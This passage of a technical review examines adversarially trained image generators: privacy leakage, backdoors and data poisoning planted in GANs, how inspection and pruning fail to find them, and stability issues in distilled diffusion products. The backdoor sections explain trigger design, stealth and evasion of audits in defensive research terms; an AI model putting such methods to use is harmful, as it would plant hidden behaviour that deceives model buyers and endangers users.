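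*On the MIA Vulnerability Gap Between Private GANs and Diffusion Models* (Sebag, Franceschi and colleagues, 2025) compares GANs with diffusion models under differential privacy, which limits how much each training record can change the weights, then adds random noise. With a privacy budget of ε, adding or removing one record can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε, apart from a small allowance. In a GAN, only the discriminator needs this protection, because the generator never receives real data. At the same ε, GANs leaked less about their training data than diffusion models did. Earlier work cited in the paper had found the same difference without differential privacy.

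They explain the result by "stability", which here means that removing one training record changes the method's loss on any sample by at most a small amount β. This is different from stability in convergence proofs. A GAN could circle its equilibrium and still depend very little on any one record, or it could converge to a generator that has memorised its data.

For an attacker who classifies images by whether their score is below or above a threshold, they proved that

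advantage ≤ 2·Q·L·β.

The advantage is the share of training images that the attacker correctly identifies minus the share of unseen images it mistakes for training images. Q limits how densely the scores can cluster, and L measures how much a score can change when the loss changes. For a GAN, L = e^u/(e^u − 1), where u is the lowest loss. If the discriminator is guessing, u is about 0.69 and L is 2. If u falls to 0.01, L is about 100. The guarantee is therefore weakest when the discriminator is almost certain about some images, which is also when overfitting is most worrying.

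### Whether stabilising training reduces leakage

Some stabilising methods reduce leakage. *Generalization in Generative Adversarial Networks* (2019) tested ways to limit the discriminator's steepness, and found that they made it behave more similarly on training and unseen data and made membership attacks less successful. Limiting steepness should have this effect, because if the slope is at most k everywhere, the scores of two images a distance d apart can differ by at most k·d, so a training image can't score far above a very similar unseen one.

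Hayes and colleagues found that, without a defence, the attack using the discriminator beat guessing by 89 and 52 points on two sets of faces. Weight normalisation, which controls the size of each layer's weights separately from their direction, reduced this only to 88 and 46 points and often made training unstable. Dropout, which randomly disables connections during training, reduced it to 70 and 23 points but slowed training considerably. BEGAN, a design intended to be easier to train, leaked much less on CIFAR-10, where the attack was 19% accurate against 10% for guessing, but the attack still reached 62% on faces.

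These tests all predate R3GAN, so they don't show how its two gradient penalties affect leakage. One of them, R1, penalises the discriminator's gradient only at the training images, so the discriminator's score could still form a flat-topped peak around each image. The penalty would then be low even though the discriminator had memorised the data.

Methods designed for privacy address memorisation more directly. *privGAN* (2020) splits the data among several pairs of networks and adds an adversary that discourages each generator from memorising its share. *Preserving Privacy in GANs Against Membership Inference Attack* (2023) reports that making the discriminator's scores for generated images less predictable made such attacks considerably less successful.

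It also proposes a better test for overfitting, which compares the whole distribution of scores instead of the average. Suppose scores follow a bell curve around 0, with a standard deviation of 1 for training images and 2 for unseen ones. The averages are equal, so a developer who compared them would find no overfitting. But an attacker who guesses that every image scoring between −1.36 and 1.36 was used in training correctly identifies 83% of the training images and wrongly flags only 50% of the unseen ones.

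Differential privacy is the only one of these defences with a formal guarantee, but it has worsened images and slowed training. In Hayes and colleagues' experiment, the attack did no better than guessing at ε = 1.5, but images were very poor when ε was below 10. At ε = 28.3, the attack was up to 85% accurate. Chen and colleagues kept good images by adding very little noise, with an FID of 15.63 instead of 14.86. This weakened the attacks but made training ten times slower, and ε was above 10 billion, which gives practically no privacy guarantee.

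Protecting privacy can also make poisoning harder to stop. *Security of Generative Adversarial Networks*, a master's thesis on the same poisoning experiments with four designs, concludes that current countermeasures probably cannot defend differentially private GANs. Federated training has a similar conflict. Jin and Li keep each discriminator inside its hospital because it could leak patients' data, but the server then cannot examine the network that the attack corrupts first.

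A discriminator may leak training data even if it is stable and doesn't overfit. Khalil, Blanco-Justicia and colleagues (2025) point out in *Membership Inference Attacks Beyond Overfitting* that machine-learning models without overfitting can still leak a small subset of their training data. An attack that fails on average may therefore succeed for a few people, and a developer who reports only its average accuracy would miss them.

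## Experiments with behaviour planted in a generator

A backdoor makes a generator return an output the attacker chose when it is given a secret latent vector. The attacker wants the generator to work well on all other latent vectors, because otherwise nobody would use it. Most of the poisoning attacks described so far aimed to ruin the generator instead.

Rawat, Levacher and Sinn (2021), in *The Devil is in the GAN*, state two conditions for the altered generator G*. If z is an ordinary random latent vector, G*(z) must have the same distribution as the real data. If z* is a secret latent vector, G*(z*) must have a distribution that the attacker has chosen, which can be a single image or a whole second kind of data.

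### What the attacks achieved

In *BAAAN*, Salem, Sautter and colleagues (2020) planted backdoors in GANs for MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CelebA. Their attacker controls the entire training run. On ordinary latent vectors, the backdoored generators had FIDs of 4.4 for MNIST (0.8% worse than a clean generator), 8.7 for CIFAR-10 (1.25% better) and 5.5 for CelebA (about 2% better). These differences are within the ordinary variation of training.

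Given secret latent vectors, the first generator drew only the digits 0 to 4, the second only cars, birds and planes, and the third only women's faces. None of these images looks suspicious by itself. The backdoor in effect causes mode dropping on command, and an auditor who fed random latent vectors to the first generator would still find all ten digits. Salem and colleagues point out that someone could use such a generator to deliberately produce unfair data.

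Rawat and colleagues chose a more conspicuous target, a coloured icon of a devil's face, which looks nothing like a digit or a CIFAR-10 photograph. They tested Salem's method and three of their own. TrAIL trains a generator from scratch, while ReD and ReX alter a finished one. The last two columns of the table give the squared pixel distance between the icon and the most similar image that each kind of inspection found.

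| Generator | FID | Closest of a million random samples | Closest image found by search |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, clean | 7.68 | 1,820 | 821 |
| MNIST, Salem's method | 9.71 | 1,824 | 0.08 |
| MNIST, TrAIL | 7.88 | 882 | 0.10 |
| MNIST, ReD | 7.04 | 1,814 | 0.002 |
| MNIST, ReX | 6.98 | 1,814 | 816 |
| CIFAR-10, clean | 51.4 | 1,078 | 263 |
| CIFAR-10, Salem's method | 54.3 | 337 | 0.22 |
| CIFAR-10, TrAIL | 53.6 | 857 | 0.51 |
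| CIFAR-10, ReD | 51.5 | 1,069 | 0.002 |
| CIFAR-10, ReX | 51.6 | 1,078 | 363 |

All eight backdoored generators reproduced the icon closely when given the secret vector, with a squared distance of at most 2.3. On MNIST, two of them had a slightly better FID than the clean generator.

Salem's method raised the FID on MNIST by 27% in this comparison, far more than the 0.8% that Salem and colleagues measured. The networks and targets differed, so neither figure is a general estimate of how much a backdoor reduces quality. A buyer usually has no clean copy to compare with, and would have no reason to consider an FID of 9.71 suspicious.

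Rawat and colleagues also planted larger and more varied targets. They altered a generator of one-second piano clips so that ten secret latent vectors produced a drum sound. They also altered a digit generator so that it produced images of clothing for a family of secret vectors. With ReD, these images had an FID of 0.97, compared with 0.41 for a generator trained only on clothing. In StyleGAN, the target was a stop sign, and the alteration changed the pixels of ordinary faces by just over 2% on average.

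### Whether unstable training exposes the attacker

An attacker who can only add images to the training data has to rely on the same adversarial training as an honest developer. Rawat and colleagues tried this attack and found that the generator reproduced the attacker's target reasonably well only when the target made up at least 10% of the data. At that level, the attack was easy to notice and training became unstable, which also hindered the attacker.

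Stable training would also have exposed this attack, because a generator that matches its training data produces the target in 10% of its ordinary samples. Even a small batch would reveal it. Rawat and colleagues mention the instability only briefly and give no measurements of it.

But data poisoning can plant hidden behaviour without ruining adversarial training. Ding, Tian and colleagues (2019), in *Poisoning Attack on Deep Generative Models in Autonomous Driving*, attacked a generator that removes raindrops from road photographs. They altered 6.25% of its training pairs, and the finished generator also turned red traffic lights green. Another version changed a speed limit from 30 to 80 km/h. A third had a backdoor with a cartoon picture as the secret input, and changed traffic lights only when that picture appeared with them. Two standard measures of image quality fell by no more than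 1.6%.

The difference probably arises because the rain-removal generator trains on matched pairs, and part of its loss compares each output directly with the correct photograph. The altered pairs can therefore teach it the hidden task even if the discriminator's corrections are poor. Rawat and colleagues' generator had no such direct comparison when they poisoned its data.

Ding and colleagues also attacked a network that enlarges photographs and trains without a discriminator. They altered 20% of the pairs, but the planted traffic lights covered only 0.008% of all pixels, compared with 0.103% for the rain-removal generator. The adversarially trained network needed fewer altered images but more altered pixels. The two networks do different jobs, so the comparison doesn't show whether joint training makes poisoning easier or harder.

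A more recent attack also works through the training data. In *Neeko*, Chu, Liu and colleagues (2025) made GANs produce images that look normal at full size but show a different picture when shrunk. The attack uses no secret latent vector, and close to 30% of the generated images contain a hidden picture. An owner could therefore publish illegal content without noticing.

The attacker in these experiments altered 30% of the training images. In a test with StyleGAN3 on faces, the FID rose by 1.36, to 4.99. Chu, Liu and colleagues call this a minor increase. The new score is about 37% above the clean score, but a developer who had trained only on the altered data would not know the clean score. The attack worked less well when the hidden pictures differed greatly from the training data. With cartoon faces hidden in chest X-rays, the FID exceeded 20.

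Chu, Liu and colleagues argue against the crude approach of adding the attacker's images openly because it could cause convergence problems, but they do not measure how often it fails. Their warning agrees with Rawat and colleagues' experience.

An attacker who alters a finished generator avoids the instability of adversarial training. ReD and ReX need neither a discriminator nor the original training data, so there is no joint training that could circle, diverge or produce strange losses that someone might notice. Altering StyleGAN took less than one day on a single graphics processor (GPU), whereas training it takes more than 41 days on the same kind of processor. The stability of the original training run matters to the attacker only because the generator must be good enough for people to want it.

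### Why developers download generators

Instability may contribute to backdoors less directly, by discouraging developers from training their own models. Rawat and colleagues argue that adversarial training requires expert knowledge, large datasets and weeks of computation, so many companies will download a finished generator instead. Anyone can upload a generator to public model collections. Companies that download one because they can't easily train their own would also struggle to train a clean one for comparison.

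This argument shows how attackers could get an opportunity, but not how often they use it. Instability is also only one reason developers download pretrained models. Even if GANs became as easy to train as Huang and colleagues hope, developers would still have to pay for data and computation. Diffusion models have no adversarial game, but developers still download them because training one is expensive.

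A downloaded generator with a backdoor produces the planted image when it is given a secret latent vector. This will practically never happen if the owner draws latent vectors at random and keeps control of the process. The attacker has to supply the vector, as a user of a web service might, or know in advance which random numbers the owner's software will produce. Rawat and colleagues therefore advise owners to secure their random number generators. They also treat it as a warning sign if a supplier tells users to draw latent vectors from an unusual distribution.

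They add that a backdoor could do harm even if nobody ever triggers it. Suppose a company has used a generator to create training data for other products and then learns that the generator can produce illegal images. It might have to withdraw the generator and examine everything it built with the data. This harm depends on someone revealing the backdoor, and it is less serious than an attacker being able to choose the output.

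Tampering with generated data can also affect models trained on it. In *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation*, Xiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) used altered images from a diffusion model to plant a backdoor in a classifier.

### Inspecting the structure and weights

Rawat and colleagues consider a buyer who has the complete model, but not the training data or the resources to train a replacement. The buyer can first examine the model without running it. Warning signs include separate branches in the computation, large blocks of zeros in the weights, unusually large constant terms, operations that make gradients impossible to calculate, and many more weights than the task seems to need.

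Running the model can reveal other signs of tampering. Some neurons may stay inactive for all ordinary latent vectors, which suggests they serve another purpose. Gradients may vanish or explode, and the output may change sharply after a tiny change to the latent vector or the weights. None of these signs proves tampering, because large networks often have unused capacity and badly trained ones can have erratic gradients.

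The pattern of zeros in the weights revealed the tampering in the small image generators altered with ReX. The altered StyleGAN's weights looked normal. It had about 18% more weights than the original, but Rawat and colleagues thought the difference too small to raise immediate alarm.

A buyer of a famous model such as StyleGAN should easily find an 18% difference in size by comparing the download with the original description. The buyer can also check whether the file is identical to the publisher's own copy, which would expose changes made by someone who re-uploaded the model, but not tampering by the publisher. A little-known generator may have no original to compare with, and Rawat and colleagues found that normal model sizes vary by a factor of ten even for similar tasks.

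One kind of tampering changes a generator's outputs only on the secret latent vectors. A buyer who can only query the model on the supplier's server can't rule this out, because no number of queries with other vectors could distinguish the tampered model from a clean one. Someone with the model file would find the tampering easily, since it requires an extra branch that standard generators don't have.

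### Why random sampling finds so little

A standard neural generator has no such branch, and its output changes continuously with the latent vector. Rawat and colleagues proved that a backdoor in a continuous generator must leave some trace in ordinary sampling if the target differs clearly from all real data and the secret vector lies where ordinary latent vectors can occur.

Suppose the target is at least ε away, in pixel distance, from every possible real image. The generator returns the target at the secret vector z*. As z moves gradually away from z*, the image also changes gradually, so it can't jump across the gap of width ε. There must be a small region around z* where the generator returns either the target or something between the target and a real image. A normal distribution gives every such region a probability above zero, so a random latent vector can land there and produce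 an image that does not belong to the data.

The theorem does not give the size of this probability, which can be extremely small. Rawat and colleagues give an example with latent vectors of 128 numbers. The secret vector has only positive entries, and the tampering also affects every other latent vector with only positive entries, so all of them give odd images. Each entry is positive with a probability of one half, so the chance of an odd image is 2⁻¹²⁸, or about 3 in 10³⁹. An inspector generating a billion images per second would need about 10²² years on average to find one.

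A leak that occurs only near the secret vector is even harder to find. The experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10 use latent vectors of 100 numbers, and two random vectors of that length are typically about 14 units apart. The probability that a random vector falls within one unit of a typical secret vector is below 1 in 10¹⁰⁰.

The experimental results match this calculation. None of the million random samples from any backdoored generator resembled the icon. In five of the eight GANs, the closest sample was about as far from the icon as the clean generator's closest sample. In the other three it was nearer, for instance at a distance of 337 instead of 1,078. An inspector could treat a smaller distance as a hint of a backdoor, but would need a copy of the target and a clean generator for comparison.

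Sampling gives an upper bound on how often the planted behaviour appears by chance. If a million independent samples contain no odd image, we can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 3 in a million random latent vectors give one. This bound is useful to an owner who draws all latent vectors at random, but it doesn't apply when an attacker chooses the vector.

The inspector also has to recognise an odd image among a million. Rawat and colleagues suggest looking at the samples farthest from the training images, or grouping the samples and examining those farthest from every group. Either method could find a devil's face among digits, but neither would detect Salem and colleagues' backdoors, because a generator that draws only the digits 0 to 4 when triggered never draws an odd image. The continuity theorem doesn't apply to these backdoors either, because it assumes a gap between the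 target and the real data.

Neeko's hidden pictures occur in a large share of the generator's output, so a small random batch will almost certainly contain some, but an inspector who views the images only at full size will miss them. In tests on the training images, three automatic grouping methods failed to separate altered images from clean ones. Chu, Liu and colleagues found differences with checks designed for this kind of image tampering, but someone had to try several image sizes or inspect frequency patterns by eye.

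### Searching for a suspected target

An inspector who has the generator's weights can search for a latent vector that produces a suspected target image, rather than waiting for random sampling to produce it. The search starts with a random latent vector and compares the generated image with the target. It then uses the generator's gradients to adjust the vector so that the image comes closer to the target, and repeats this many times. Rawat and colleagues ran each search from five random starting points.

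The search found the icon in six of the eight backdoored GANs, each time to within a distance of 0.51. The closest match from the clean generators was at a distance of 821 on MNIST and 263 on CIFAR-10, so the result was clear. The search also succeeded on all three VAEs that Rawat and colleagues had altered, bringing the total to nine of eleven.

The search failed on two GANs, both altered with ReX. It came no closer to the icon than one would expect with a clean generator. An adapted search did better, but it required details of the alteration that a buyer would be unlikely to have. Inspecting the weights would have caught both generators, which is why Rawat and colleagues recommend combining several checks. For StyleGAN, whose weights looked normal, they thought only a search could reveal the backdoor.

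The success rate of nine in eleven applies to an inspector who already has the target image. An inspector might instead suspect pornography or a company's confidential photographs without knowing which picture to look for. Rawat and colleagues suggest searching for images with certain features of the suspected target, or for images far from the average training sample. Their results do not show how well these broader searches would work. A failed search therefore rules out only the targets the inspector thought of, and only if the generator's gradients are usable.

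### Odd images from clean generators

A successful search does not prove tampering either, because a clean generator can produce images unlike its training data. Pasquini, Mingione and Bernaschi (2019), in *Adversarial Out-domain Examples for Generative Models*, searched the latent spaces of unaltered generators. A Progressive GAN trained only on faces produced images that were not faces. A DCGAN trained on CIFAR-10 closely reproduced pictures from five other datasets.

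A generator's training constrains its output on typical latent vectors. The discriminator scores only images made from latent vectors drawn during training, and even a million of these cover only a tiny part of a 100-dimensional space. Some of the remaining vectors can produce images that would almost never appear in random sampling.

Pasquini and colleagues also tried to make these latent vectors look like ordinary random inputs. Depending on the generator, 99% to 100% of the vectors passed a test of whether they could plausibly have come from the expected distribution. A web service that screens latent vectors this way would have accepted nearly all of them. The search required the generator's weights, but an attacker can often get these because many generators are public or run on the user's own device.

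The images matched their targets more closely when the latent vectors were longer. For the CIFAR-10 generator with normally distributed inputs, the average squared error fell by about 65% when the vector length increased from 100 to 512 entries. It fell by 49% for photographs of house numbers and by 31% for coloured digits. A generator with more inputs offers more ways to adjust an image, so it may be easier to drive to unwanted outputs even if nobody has tampered with it.

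Earlier work had found similar weaknesses in generators that take an image as input. In *Adversarial examples for generative models*, Kos, Fischer and Song (2017) crafted inputs to attack VAEs and VAE-GANs, which combine a VAE with a discriminator. One of their attacks made the model reconstruct an image chosen by the attacker instead of the input.

An inspector who finds an odd image therefore needs to know how close a clean generator of the same design could come to it. In Rawat and colleagues' MNIST experiments, the clean generator's distance from the planted image was 821, compared with 0.1 or less for the generators that had been tampered with. The gap could be much smaller for a design that can reproduce almost any picture. Rawat and colleagues cite evidence that StyleGAN's later layers can reproduce a wide range of images unlike its training data, so finding a stop sign by adjusting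 those layers directly would be very weak evidence of tampering. Finding it from an ordinary latent vector would be stronger evidence.

Whether the generator has a backdoor may not matter to an owner who is concerned about what users can make it draw. A clean generator that produces an offensive image from a crafted vector causes the same embarrassment as a backdoored one. Checking images before publication would catch offensive ones from either generator, as long as the offensive content is visible.

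### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A buyer who can't find a backdoor may still be able to remove it. Rawat and colleagues tried pruning, which switches off the neurons in one layer that are least active on ordinary latent vectors. Switching off half of that layer changed ordinary digits little. It badly distorted the icon in the generators altered with TrAIL, ReD and ReX, but the backdoor planted with Salem's method survived.

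Rawat and colleagues also trained new generators to copy the backdoored ones on ordinary latent vectors. This training did not include the secret vector, so it did not teach the copies to produce the planted image. Given the secret vector, none of the four copies produced the icon, and the squared distance between their output and the icon was between 980 and 2,314. This repair changed ordinary digits by an average squared distance of 12 to 24, whereas ReD had changed them by only 0.11. They did not show that the repair works for large generators, and a buyer with enough skill and computing power might prefer to train a new model.

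Ding and colleagues found that pruning the rain-removal generator damaged its ability to remove raindrops without fully removing the hidden task. The pruned generator turned some red traffic lights black instead of green, which is still dangerous for a self-driving car. The researchers also tried to separate altered training pairs from clean ones by grouping the network's internal activations, but each of the two groups contained about half of the altered pairs. Both defences had worked on classifiers, where a planted behaviour has to change a single decision, whereas in an image generator it may change only a small part of a large picture.

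Noise filters weakened Neeko's hidden pictures but also blurred the visible ones, and the FID rose to 43.03. An owner would have to decide whether images of that quality were still useful.

### Defences from 2025 and 2026

Some newer defences try to recover the secret input, or trigger, without knowing the target. *A Dual-Purpose Framework for Backdoor Defense and Backdoor Amplification in Diffusion Models* (2025) describes a method that looks for a possible trigger in a diffusion model, then adds it to many different samples of random noise. A clean model should still produce varied images, so nearly identical ones suggest a backdoor.

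A backdoor with several targets could pass this test because its images would vary. A second test calculates a Kullback–Leibler divergence for the suspect model and compares it with the values for several clean diffusion models. The method flags a model if either test does, which catches more backdoors but produces more false alarms. If each test wrongly flagged 5% of clean models, and the errors were independent, the combination would wrongly flag almost 10%.

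*Backdoor Sentinel* (2026) uses the consistency of noise over time to detect and remove backdoors in diffusion models. It cites NaviDet (2025), a defence that looks for unusual changes in neuron activity when a text-to-image model receives a suspicious prompt. GANs and one-step generators that imitate a diffusion model produce an image in one pass, so a check that compares successive denoising steps cannot be used on them. Searching for a trigger that makes different inputs give similar images seems easier to transfer, but a test on diffusion models does not show that this search would find a single secret latent vector in a GAN.

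*DEFUSE* (2026) concerns encoders, which turn images into lists of features. Its threat model includes the same supply-chain attack, in which someone releases a backdoored model on a public platform. The defender can only query the encoder, and tries to identify suspicious images by reconstructing each one from its features and checking whether its content matches the original. This is easier than showing that a whole model has no backdoor, because the defender already has the input that might contain the trigger. A GAN's input is a list of random numbers, with no visible content to compare with the output.

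## Observations of adversarially trained generators in use

The backdoor experiments were mostly attacks on standalone GANs. In image and video products, developers now often use adversarial training to speed up a diffusion model. A diffusion model may run a large network dozens of times to make one picture, so developers train a faster version, called the student, that needs only one or a few runs. Many developers train the student against a discriminator.

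### Products with a discriminator in their training

By September 2025, ByteDance had added its image generator Seedream 4.0 to the Doubao and Jimeng platforms. According to *Seedream 4.0* (2025), the generator makes a 2K image in about 1.4 seconds, partly because of adversarial distillation.

*FLUX.1 Kontext* (Batifol, Diagne and colleagues, 2025) describes an image editor from Black Forest Labs. The "pro" version finished its training against a discriminator, whereas the "dev" version used a distillation method without one. But both versions rely on an autoencoder, which compresses images into a smaller code and rebuilds them. Black Forest Labs trained this autoencoder with an adversarial objective, so even the dev version produces every image through a network that learned from a discriminator. When the autoencoder rebuilt ImageNet photographs, its typical error was about 7 brightness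 levels out of 255, compared with about 14 for an older Stable Diffusion autoencoder. This average doesn't show whether small details, such as fine print, were preserved or replaced with plausible substitutes.

*HiDream-I1* (2025) describes an image generator that needs about 50 steps, and two faster versions trained against a discriminator to keep their images sharp. *One-Forcing* (2026) lists several video methods that also train against a discriminator, including one that generates frame by frame for live streaming. *SeedVR2* (2025) uses adversarial training to restore and enlarge videos in one step. An enlarging tool has to add detail that its input lacks, so it can invent content, as the medical image generators did.

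Searching product documents for "adversarial training" would overcount adversarially trained generators. Batifol and colleagues also use the phrase for a safety measure against abusive imagery. In that context, the phrase normally means training a model on attempts to misuse it.

### How the discriminator enters distillation

*Adversarial Diffusion Distillation* (Sauer, Lorenz et al., 2023) introduced the method behind SDXL-Turbo, a widely used fast image generator. The method trains a student model that starts with the weights of a pretrained diffusion model. In training, the student receives a real image mixed with noise and returns a clean image in one pass. At the highest noise level, nothing of the real image remains, so the student works from noise alone, as it does in use.

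The student's output then receives two corrections. A discriminator scores it against real images. The software also adds fresh noise to the output and lets a frozen diffusion model, the teacher, remove that noise. The squared difference between the student's image and the teacher's version is the distillation loss. The student minimises

L = L_adversarial + 2.5·L_distillation.

Most of the discriminator is pretrained too. It adds small trainable parts to DINOv2, a frozen network that turns images into features. Training applies the R1 penalty to those features instead of to pixels.

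Sauer and colleagues changed one element at a time and measured the FID on 5,000 images:

| Training | FID |
|---|---|
| Full method | 20.6 |
| Without the distillation loss | 20.8 |
| Without the adversarial loss | 315.6 |
| Student with random starting weights | 293.6 |
| Larger DINOv2 network in the discriminator | 24.0 |

The paper calls both losses essential, but removing the distillation loss raised the FID by only 0.2 and barely changed how well images matched their prompts. In this comparison, the student's performance depends much more on its starting weights and the discriminator than on the distillation loss.

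The student with random weights collapsed. However, each of these runs used only 512,000 images (4,000 steps of 128 images), whereas even Huang and colleagues' short GAN comparisons used 5 million. The result shows that a pretrained start makes very short adversarial training possible, but it leaves open whether a random start would work with longer training.

Starting from a pretrained model also changes how coverage can fail. An ordinary GAN has to learn every kind of image during adversarial training and may never learn some of them. A student starts with the kinds its diffusion model learned but may lose some of them.

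### Whether the student has to keep every mode

*SDXL-Lightning* (2024) points out that the adversarial loss alone does not make the student follow the teacher's path from noise to image, so it does not ensure that the student produces the full range of images. A student could score well with the discriminator by producing convincing images of only a few kinds.

Giving the discriminator the noise as well as the image can help prevent this. If the teacher turns one noise pattern into a terrier and another into a poodle, a student that returns the terrier for both produces a mismatched pair, which the discriminator can penalise. *Understanding Diffusion Acceleration* (2026), a review, explains that SDXL-Lightning uses this condition during distillation and then removes it for fine-tuning. *SD3.5-Flash* (2025) describes this combination as relaxing mode coverage. Without the condition, a student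 that cannot copy the teacher exactly can make a different, sharper image, but it can also drop a mode.

The discriminator's reference images also affect what a generator can learn to draw. SD3.5-Flash trained on images from a larger model because they match their prompts well and have consistent quality. If the larger model never draws a certain kind of person or object, training on its output won't teach the student to draw it. Training on real photographs avoids this limit, but the student then depends on what those photographs cover.

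### Collapse in a very large GAN

In *Diffusion Adversarial Post-Training for One-Step Video Generation*, Lin, Xia and colleagues (2025) trained a one-step generator at ByteDance directly on real images and videos, without a teacher in the adversarial stage. The generator and the discriminator each have 8 billion weights, which may make the pair one of the largest GANs reported.

Adversarial training collapsed when Lin and colleagues started it directly from a pretrained diffusion model. They therefore first taught the model to generate images in one step, using an ordinary squared-error loss. The resulting model produced very blurry images, with an FID of 119.6, but it was a usable starting point for adversarial training, which reduced the FID to 27.9.

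The discriminator also started from the diffusion model, which takes the current noise level as an input. Training collapsed when this input was set to zero, the seemingly natural choice for clean images, because the diffusion model had learned nothing useful at that setting. Using randomly chosen noise levels instead solved the problem.

Training also needed a gradient penalty. R1 requires the software to differentiate a gradient a second time, which the standard tools for very large models did not support. Lin and colleagues replaced it with

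(D(x) − D(x + n))²,

where x is a real sample and n is a little random noise. If the score is nearly linear over such a short distance, the average of this square is the variance of the noise times ‖∇D(x)‖², the quantity that R1 penalises. Without this penalty, the discriminator's loss quickly approached zero and the generator produced plates of plain colour. Arjovsky and Bottou's analysis of nearly perfect discriminators predicts trouble of this kind, and it evidently still occurs with networks thousands of times larger than theirs.

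The generator collapsed to similar output across different prompts and random inputs when trained with batches of 256 videos, but not with batches of 1,024. The final run used batches of 2,048. This compares only two batch sizes on one model, so it does not establish a general rule. Shi and colleagues, however, had found that GANs trained with large batches collapsed frequently.

Lin and colleagues also stopped training early. They kept the image generator after 350 updates because the structure of its images deteriorated with further training. Like BigGAN, the released method therefore uses a generator saved when its images were good, although training had not stabilized.

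Other developers have used different remedies. *Kandinsky 5.0* (2025), which describes a family of image and video generators, reports that adding noise to images before they reach the discriminator made training much more stable. This resembles the instance noise that damps the Dirac-GAN. Lin and colleagues added no noise to their images, to avoid artefacts in the output. Kandinsky's developers gave the discriminator a learning rate 100 times the generator's and limited the size of each gradient, whereas Lin and colleagues used equal learning rates and no such limit. Both teams obtained working generators, so neither set of choices is necessary in general, and a developer with a new model still has to experiment.

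*Adversarial Distribution Matching for Diffusion Distillation Towards Efficient Image and Video Synthesis* (2025) describes one of the methods that Seedream 4.0 draws on. It treats one-step distillation as extremely difficult and adds an adversarial stage only to prepare the student for the main stage. This extra stage uses two discriminators, one for compressed images and one for pixels.

### What quality tests reveal about variety

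Lin and colleagues compared several one-step generators with the 25-step diffusion models they came from. People chose the better image in each pair for fidelity (realism and detail) and for structure (correct objects and bodies). A positive percentage means they preferred the one-step image more often.

| One-step generator | FID, one step | FID, 25 steps | Fidelity | Structure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
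| FLUX-Schnell | 24.9 | 31.8 | −36.6% | −24.4% |
| SDXL-Lightning | 28.9 | 25.1 | −7.7% | −15.1% |
| SD3.5-Large-Turbo | 61.6 | 25.1 | −94.4% | −30.1% |
| Lin and colleagues' generator | 27.9 | 26.9 | +37.2% | −13.1% |

FLUX-Schnell had a better FID than the slower FLUX model, although people clearly preferred the slower model's images.

The structural errors are plausibly connected to how a generator moves between modes. When Lin and colleagues changed the random input gradually, the diffusion model switched abruptly from one kind of picture to another, while the one-step generator passed through intermediate pictures in which, for example, one object became two. Gao and Li had called such blends mode mixture. Lin and colleagues suspect that a single pass through the network lacks the capacity for sharp switches. The structural errors were worse in video, where the score for structure was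 −38.5%.

None of this measures how much the images for one prompt vary. A generator that always drew the same excellent portrait of "a doctor" could do well in every pairwise comparison. Preference tests may even reward uniformity. Batifol and colleagues observed that asking people which image they prefer favours oversaturated colours, central subjects and similar styles.

This weakens the claim in *Seedream 4.0* that its adversarial framework avoids mode collapse and improves diversity. The generator led two public rankings in September 2025, but those rankings are based on choices between individual images, so they don't test the claim.

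Sauer and colleagues had to choose between variety and quality when weighting the distillation loss. One weighting gave an FID of 20.6. Another gave 21.8 but produced images that matched the prompt better, and they used it for their final model. They interpreted the first weighting's lower FID as a sign of more diverse images, which implies that their choice gave up some diversity, though FID alone can't confirm this.

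Adversarial training can also help restore lost variety. A common alternative, distribution matching distillation, usually minimises the average of log(student's probability/teacher's probability) over the student's own images. If the teacher draws cats and dogs equally often, a student that draws only cats has a loss of log 2, or about 0.69, while a student that draws things the teacher never would has an infinite loss. The objective therefore penalises omissions much less than strange images. *Flash-DMD* (2025) combines this objective with a discriminator that compares the student's images with real ones, and claims that this makes the student less likely to concentrate on a few modes. That is plausible, since real images include the kinds that the student has dropped. But the discriminator corrects only images that the student makes, so it may not bring back a mode that has disappeared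 completely.

### Tracing a missing group in a product

Mode dropping is only one possible reason that a product rarely shows a certain group of people. Suppose the group makes up 30% of the population, 10% of the training photographs, 8% of the diffusion model's output, and 4% of the output of the distilled student model used in the product. An auditor who compares the product with the population finds a gap of 26 percentage points. Of these, 20 were already present in the training data, the diffusion model added 2, and distillation added 4.

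Only the comparison between the diffusion model and its student isolates the effect of distillation. With the same prompts and correct labels, about 760 images from each model are enough to detect a fall from 8% to 4%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 5% risk of missing the fall. The test takes little work for the developer, who has both models. To attribute the fall to the discriminator specifically, the developer would also need a student trained without one.

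Outsiders can usually test only the finished product. Seedream 4.0 uses a separate model to rewrite users' prompts, and its developers trained it on human preferences. Either step could change who appears in the images. An outsider who submits prompts and counts faces can establish that a group is missing, which may be all a user needs to know, but can't tell whether adversarial training caused the omission.

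The same difficulty applies to face filters that change a person's skin tone or features. An auditor can measure the change directly against each person's original photograph, without needing a population estimate. But a filter whose training data contained few dark-skinned faces could lighten skin even if its generator matched those data perfectly, much as CycleGAN removed tumours from scans.

### Two difficult runs on biological images

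Researchers with small datasets still train GANs from scratch. In *Genome-to-Image Translation*, Huynh, Le and colleagues (2026) tried to predict what *E. coli* bacteria look like from their DNA. They had 167,356 images of single cells, but these came from only 22 bacterial samples. Their generator receives the antibiotic, a random vector and a numerical summary of the sample's genome. They chose WGAN-GP partly for its stability.

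In early runs, the generator produced only black images. Huynh and colleagues think black images satisfied the objective before the discriminator had learned to give useful corrections. After they added a reconstruction loss, which trains the generator to rebuild real images it is given, the black images disappeared.

The generator then produced the same "average colony" for every genome and antibiotic. The reconstruction loss couldn't prevent this, because a network that receives the real image can rebuild it without using the genome. The discriminator received only the image, so it couldn't check whether the image matched the genome and antibiotic. Huynh and colleagues solved the problem by also giving the discriminator those two inputs, which let it penalise realistic cells that didn't match them.

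They don't say how many runs failed, and they didn't test each remedy separately in the final design, so their explanations of these failures are only plausible. Still, the first failure was obvious at a glance, while someone who looked at a single image might have mistaken the second for success.

A similarity score would not have been a reliable warning. Huynh and colleagues later compared seven versions of the generator, and the one with by far the worst FID, 233.64, tied for the best average similarity to real cells. They chose the final checkpoint by the FID of its worst combination of sample and antibiotic, instead of the overall FID, to avoid neglecting a rare combination.

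They also used the generated cells to help a classifier recognise antibiotic resistance. On bacterial samples the classifier had not been trained on, average accuracy rose for all three antibiotics, from 56% to 61%, 32% to 38% and 75% to 79%, but none of these gains was statistically significant. Between 68% and 74% of the images in those test sets showed resistant bacteria, so always answering "resistant" would have been more accurate than the improved classifier for two of the three antibiotics.

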